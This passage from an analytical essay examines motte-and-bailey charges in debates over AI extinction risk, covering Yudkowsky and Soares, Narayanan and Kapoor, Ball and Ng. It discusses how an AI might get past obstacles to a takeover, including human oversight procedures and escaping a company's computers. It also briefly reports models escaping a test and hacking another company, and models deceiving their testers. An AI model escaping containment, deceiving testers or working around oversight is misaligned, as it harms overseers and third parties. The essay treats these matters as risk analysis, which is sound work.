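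Yudkowsky's record gives some reason to suspect overconfidence. Shariatmadari (2025), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Guardian, recalls him once claiming that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent "and still be right". Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) calls the first part of the book essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried about AI, but says the book looks overconfident.

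Zvi Mowshowitz defends a weaker version of the claim without switching between it and the strong one. He writes that he is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, and changes their title to "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies". He then argues that "probably" is enough to make building it highly unwise, so readers can see both his claim and what he thinks follows from it.

Critics can also admire MIRI's honesty while rejecting its arguments. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's communications policy appreciated the plain speaking but called Yudkowsky's view that it is easier to predict where AI will end up than how it will get there a "cop-out". Somebody replied that we can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. That is true, but climate scientists rely on well-tested physics and long records, and nobody has either for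 superintelligence.

Collier does say that the authors use facts about today's AI when these support their case and otherwise "retreat to the realm of pure reason". If she is right, this is a serious fault, because it makes their thesis very hard to refute. But they would be changing the type of argument, not their claim that everyone will die.

### What remains of the charge

If the authors switch between claims, they most likely do so between the title and the thesis. The thesis applies only to superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and understanding, but the title omits this condition. The authors sometimes omit it elsewhere too, as when they write on their website about the companies racing to build superintelligence, "If they get there, everyone dies." Some readers object that the authors equivocate between the two versions.

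Someone can be nearly certain of the thesis and still think the title's claim is only slightly more likely than not. Suppose she is 95% sure of the thesis, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that techniques and understanding will still be much like today's when somebody builds superintelligence. If they have improved a lot by then, she puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Her overall probability that everyone dies if anyone builds it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 53%.

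The title's claim follows from the thesis only if progress before superintelligence won't be enough to save us. Two of the replies that Kraus quotes defend this point, on the grounds that AI systems can't safely do the alignment research for us and that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus finds these replies unconvincing, but they argue for the bolder claim, whereas the four-part test requires a retreat from it.

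They also have good reason to want readers to remember the condition. MIRI's policy is that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. That hope makes no sense if the title is true unconditionally. Even the narrower thesis is far bolder than the modest claim, since someone who retreated to it would still be saying that the companies' present course ends in everyone's death.

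Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction". Their thesis doesn't depend on Sable's particular route, just as you can be sure that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. A reader might also suspect that the disclaimer is a convenient excuse, since a vivid story can persuade people of things that its authors then decline to defend. That suspicion would be justified only if Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the story to show that disaster is likely and then disowned it when somebody found a flaw in it.

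The motte-and-bailey charge fits the endorsements on their website better. They present these as a promising sign that serious people are responding well to the book, but the endorsers' claims vary widely in strength. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised a US president on national security, calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly" lead to human annihilation. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, praises its account of risks that advanced AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general, says he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction but favours prudent steps against the worst case.

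Counting all three endorsements as support for the strong claim would justify the critics' complaint. However, the authors print Shanahan's doubts in full, and they mention the endorsements to show that officials will discuss the subject, not to prove that extinction is nearly certain. A reader who sees only the famous names might still think that all three people support the strong claim.

Interviews are the hardest test, because an interviewer can press a speaker who has no time to prepare an answer. In WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the reporter Martin Kaste asks Soares whether everything around us will really go away in a few years. Soares says he can't tell him when, and that it might be a couple of years or a dozen. He then adds, "But yeah, this around us is what's at stake." He concedes uncertainty only about the date, which he never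 claimed to know in the book, and stands by the outcome. But Kaste asked about timing, so the exchange doesn't show what Soares would say if someone challenged his certainty.

Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes an interview about the book in which Yudkowsky told Ezra Klein that humanity is like ants whose heap is in the way of a skyscraper. The builders kill the ants without hating them. The analogy explains why an AI might kill us without meaning to, and Yudkowsky shows no sign of retreating to "AI could be dangerous".

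Neither author is known to have answered a challenge to near-certainty, in an interview or reply, by defending only the existence of a serious risk and then returning to the strong claim. Both have talked about AI in public for many hours, so the transcripts may contain an example. The closest thing found is Soares's bridge comparison, in which he argued for drastic action from a range of risk estimates, some of them quite modest. But he was defending the policy claim, and he didn't offer the disagreement among experts as proof that disaster is nearly certain.

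## The same charge against people who dismiss the risk

People who dismiss the danger of AI can make the same move. They claim that everyone can ignore the risk, or that governments needn't regulate AI at all (the bailey), and when challenged, they retreat to the claim that disaster isn't certain, or that the evidence for it is speculative (the motte).

Suppose Omar tells Nora at the next dinner that the fuss about AI is nonsense and governments should leave the companies alone. Nora asks how he knows, and Omar says, "Nobody's proved it's going to happen, have they?" She admits that nobody has, so he repeats that governments should leave the companies alone.

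This invented exchange meets all four parts of the test for a motte and bailey. Omar's motte, that disaster isn't certain, is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, even 95%. His bailey is true only if the risk is too small to justify even the least demanding precaution. If that precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 2.5%, his motte is true and his bailey false for every risk between 2.5% and certainty.

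Few such charges are documented. *Levels of Doom* applied the motte-and-bailey terms to people who want AI to replace humanity but promise the public abundance. That is closer to concealment than to a motte-and-bailey, unless they also retreat to the promise when somebody challenges what they hope for. In a related complaint, Dean Ball, himself a sceptic about extinction, says in his 2026 essay *2023* that the "anti-doom" crowd tries to deny almost every risk that seems exotic to it, especially if the risk might make developers responsible for reducing it. He doesn't name anyone or describe a retreat.

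Critics more often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger than of dismissing it. A company that dismissed it would fit the motte-and-bailey charge if, for example, its lobbyist told legislators that the danger was imaginary, its chief scientist answered their questions by saying only that experts disagree, and the lobbyist then went back to calling the danger imaginary. This example is hypothetical, and no AI company is known to have done this.

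### An impression that nobody has stated

The clearest use of the phrase against sceptics is in a comment under *The Doomers Were Right*. The post responds to people who say past warnings about new technology were always foolish, and mentions that Yann LeCun once compared fears of AI to fears of coffee. It argues that many of the old warnings came true: coffee shops bred revolutionaries, textile machines put people out of work, and books made memorising poems less valuable.

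A commenter called this cherry-picking and listed some failed predictions, including the Rapture and mass death from the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates. The commenter said sceptics claim that people tend to overestimate new threats, not that no technology ever did harm, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could rebut their claim.

One commenter replied that this "seems like a motte-and-bailey", with the claim about human bias as the motte and a general "vibe" that doomers have always been wrong as the bailey. The commenter agreed that a stronger argument would be better, but said that nobody should need a long, airtight one to push back against a vibe. Another commenter doubted that a few successes would change the impression, because so many predictions had failed.

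Rebutting an impression does differ from rebutting a stated claim, because an impression leaves the exact claim unstated. One good counterexample is enough to rebut the impression that doomers are *always* wrong, but the post's examples barely affect the impression that they are *usually* wrong. Rebutting that would require counting how often they have been wrong. Anyone who wants to rebut the impression should therefore first put it into words.

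A vibe also can't be attributed to a particular person. The person who made the charge quoted nobody who first said that doomers are always wrong and then retreated to the claim about bias. The first commenter had made only the milder claim, so the charge against that commenter fails.

The post also has a bold version and a modest version of its claim. Its title says the doomers were right, but the text concedes that they got many details wrong and that most of the changes were worth having. It counts the prediction that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to devil worship as partly successful, because audiences now accept a devil or an orc as a hero. The first commenter pointed out that having an orc for a hero isn't satanism. But the post makes its concessions openly, and made them before anyone had objected.

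### "AI is normal technology"

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their title is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Combining the three could easily support a motte and bailey, in which a speaker defends the description, which is the easiest part, and then acts as if the prescription followed. A reader in one online discussion asked why Narayanan and Kapoor had put all three under a single adjective.

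They do argue for each part separately. For the description, they cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though using it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in testing but missed two-thirds of real cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

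Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their factories around it, which took nearly 40 years. Their argument about safety is different. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, people would stop using it long before they trusted it with something important. They treat AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of other AI.

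For the prescription, they argue that governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the prediction is wrong. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protection meet this standard. They acknowledge that releasing powerful models for anyone to use does not. It would help if AI is normal, by preventing a few companies from controlling it, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They still recommend it, cautiously and with readiness to change course. This part of the prescription therefore depends on the prediction, and someone who accepts only the description has no reason yet to support it.

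The word "normal" has worried even friendly readers. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, is "deeply sympathetic" to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but not to that word. The EA Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that the word is wrong for a view that seems to allow something like human-level AI within a few decades. A Jotwell review favorable to the label points out that the argument is compatible with laws against present harms such as deepfakes. So anyone who quotes the title as a reason to regulate nothing is making a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

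They come closest to a retreat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025 to clear up confusion. There they say they are making "a very weak claim", one that many readers find almost tautological. They claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to shape the results. They add that anyone who shares this view of cause and effect subscribes to their thesis. But the original essay also makes a very strong claim, that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

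This looks more like clarification than retreat, because they were answering readers who had misunderstood "normal", not readers who had challenged the claim about control. The guide also repeats that claim, saying that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". And it tells readers that they can consistently accept the economic argument while rejecting the one about safety, which a writer using the first to win acceptance for the second would be unlikely to point out.

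However, the weak claim is less weak than they suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did harm during a test, when they escaped and hacked another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a model in a test counts as deploying it. That would save the claim but weaken their case for worrying less about development, since developers run such tests all the time. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, which a tautology cannot be, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

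*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, comes close to accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey". It grants that AI may spread slowly through the economy, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. It also says that two of their predictions are already failing, namely that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which an AI with personal information about its opponents usually out-argued humans. This evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, but the projection is only that AI will match the best forecasters, and losing a debate doesn't harm the loser's interests.

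The word "speculative" is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI that acts against its makers' intentions. They define a speculative risk as one that may really be zero, where further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The LessWrong post replies that AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future choices that nobody can measure today. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may really mean "low" when they write "speculative".

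A risk can be speculative by their definition without being negligible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind the misalignment story are true, and a 50% chance of disaster if they are. The risk is speculative in their sense, but it is still 5%. A government that has to decide today has as much reason to act on it as on any other 5% risk. But research might soon show whether the true figure is zero or 50%, which is a good reason to fund the research and sometimes a reason to wait. A politician who took "speculative" to mean "negligible" would be confusing the defensible claim (the motte) with the stronger one (the bailey).

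Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point to Scott Alexander's long response to the essay because they thought he had talked past them. For instance, he considers AI that improves itself a central issue, while they think obstacles outside the system would still limit what it could do. They may be right that the two sides hold different worldviews, but anyone could give that reason for not answering a hard question. Still, declining to answer isn't a retreat to a safer claim, and they have since debated several people who disagree with them.

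### Does an AI need to be all-powerful?

Ball subtitled his essay "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". He mainly argues that intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence. He asks readers to imagine a baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would grow up to invent all of modern science. Most knowledge comes from experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is.

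He also imagines a dry planet that is about to gain rain and seasons. He says no amount of intelligence could work out exactly where its lakes and rivers will be in 50 years any faster than they form. Other knowledge is secret, or exists only in the shared habits of a large organisation. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows how to do everything the company does.

Ball concludes that an AI that tried to take over the world would fail even if nobody had aligned it or built safeguards against it. He argues that it would need capital, face systems it can't predict, have to discover knowledge that people deliberately hide, and repeatedly run into procedures that involve human oversight. Based on the combination of these obstacles, he calls existential risk "highly unlikely" and not worth extreme measures such as bans.

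A reply on LessWrong objects that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to wipe us out, only better than we are. It compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should think about how big it will be in a year. Once AI runs the factories, the laboratories and much of the army, it won't need to deduce physics from a falling apple. Yudkowsky has claimed that a superintelligence could do this, and Ball criticises the claim. Ball himself imagines a future in which a version of Anthropic's Claude is so deeply embedded in American infrastructure that life without it is hard to picture.

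A reader commenting on Ball's essay argued that predicting every lake on a planet is far harder than doing all the work that people now do, and that an AI that could do that work might already be dangerous. Humans build the most complicated chipmaking machines without being omniscient. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, adds that intelligent agents often steer what they can't predict, as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. For example, someone who wanted a lake in a particular valley on Ball's planet could build a dam.

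These replies are right that the limits Ball describes most vividly don't protect us from a less powerful AI. His list of obstacles is a better argument, but its strength depends on how likely an AI is to get past each one. An AI with a 10% chance of getting past each of the four would get past all of them 0.01% of the time, if the chances were independent. Ball gave the same probability in his debate with Tegmark, though he didn't say he calculated it this way. If people had already given the AI money, laboratories and authority, its chance at each obstacle might be 90%, and it would get past all four about 66% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since an AI with plenty of money could pay people to help it past the other obstacles.

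Some of Ball's critics overstated his claim. One said his argument would equally prove that humans can't cause human extinction, but Ball says only that a takeover is very unlikely to succeed, and many people would say the same of a human who tried it. The person who wrote the LessWrong reply said in a comment that Ball "totally rules out" extinction, then changed this to "highly unlikely" when somebody objected. Another participant thought the real question was whether the particular things an AI would need to do are implausibly hard. The participant said that making a pathogen that kills everyone might be, but that escaping from a company's computers and persuading people clearly are not.

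If the critics are right, Ball has refuted an easy opponent and argued weakly against a harder one. He hasn't used a motte and bailey, because he states and argues for the bold claim that extinction is highly unlikely. He also doesn't hold the bolder claim that AI risk can be ignored. He expects criminals and terrorists to misuse AI, perhaps catastrophically, and says nobody knows how well present alignment methods will work on much smarter systems.

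He comes closest to switching between claims when he describes his opponents. He first says that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything". He then admits that most are too clever to say so, and instead accuses them of being vague about its abilities. Later he returns to a bold version, that doomers think intelligence is the only thing holding back progress. Yudkowsky's most extreme remarks give this some support, but they don't show what the others believe.

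### "It could happen"

In 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, promised in a letter called *Existential Risk* to keep an open mind and talk to people who took the danger seriously. He reported back that autumn in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch. The people he met worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might inadvertently drive us extinct, as we have other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and said they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

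Ng's answer works well against the strong claim. If someone says that AI will probably kill everyone but can offer only "it could happen" in support, they have defended the motte, which is the modest claim that AI could do so. But Ng doesn't refute the modest claim, and the people he spoke to may never have meant anything stronger.

The comparison to aliens is meant to show that a danger can be possible and still not be worth worrying about. That is true of some dangers, but the comparison assumes that AI is one of them. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring hostile aliens here. A danger can also be large even when the arguments for it are vague.

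Ng's letter goes on to call the fears "phantoms" and to oppose licences for large AI models. Besides objecting that the arguments are vague, he says that licences would hold back open-source developers and slow innovation, and that some large companies want them in order to avoid competition. These are reasonable objections to one policy, but they don't show that every precaution would be too burdensome, and Ng agrees that much work remains to make AI safer. The letter also doesn't describe anyone challenging him, so it doesn't show how he would respond.

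A critic can find a warning too vague without concluding that the danger is imaginary. In September 2026, a reporter for Fortune (2026) made much the same objection to Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, saying it was vague and lacked proof or specific examples that the public and regulators could act on. But she thought the exchange between Coxon and Anthropic underlined how grave and urgent the situation was, and she wanted more information.

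### Who has to prove what

A reader of Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* wrote that anyone who opposes the "doomer" position ends up having to prove a negative. Requiring proof that disaster is impossible would be unfair, but a sceptic needs only good reason to think it unlikely enough. An insurer can offer cheap fire cover without proving that a house will never burn down.

The policy a sceptic wants to reject determines how low they have to show the risk is. Suppose a ban would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 19%, and a system for reporting accidents would be worthwhile above 0.6%. A sceptic who opposes only the ban has to show that the risk is below 19%, but one who opposes the reporting system because the risk is too small has to show that it is below 0.6%, which takes far better evidence. Similarly, advocates who say disaster is nearly certain have to support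 a very high probability, while those who want accident reports have to support only a low one.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while nobody can prove much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts it on governments, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tegmark thinks companies should have to show that their systems are safe. The essay's principle can also support his view, since a company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone else to danger based on its own controversial belief that the danger is small. Neither rule changes how likely disaster is, so a sceptic can't treat an advocate's failure to prove the danger as proof of safety.

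Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". A reactive approach works for dangers that first appear as small accidents, and it fits his belief that extinction is highly unlikely. But it works badly for a disaster that leaves nobody to react, so anyone who relies on that approach has to defend that belief first.

People who warn of a risk can also make their warnings easier to check. One commenter under *The Doomers Were Right* said that the better warnings about Y2K were specific enough to tell people how to prevent the damage. Engineers could set a computer's clock to one second before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what broke. Nobody can preview a superintelligence in the same way, but developers can test for particular steps towards disaster, such as a model trying to escape or deceiving its testers.

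People still argue about whether the Y2K warnings were right. Another commenter recalled hearing that countries that had done little to prepare also came through well, which would suggest the danger was exaggerated. Others answered that those countries had benefited from repairs to Western software, or had few old computers. Most people now remember only that nothing much happened, which could be because the warnings were foolish or because they worked.
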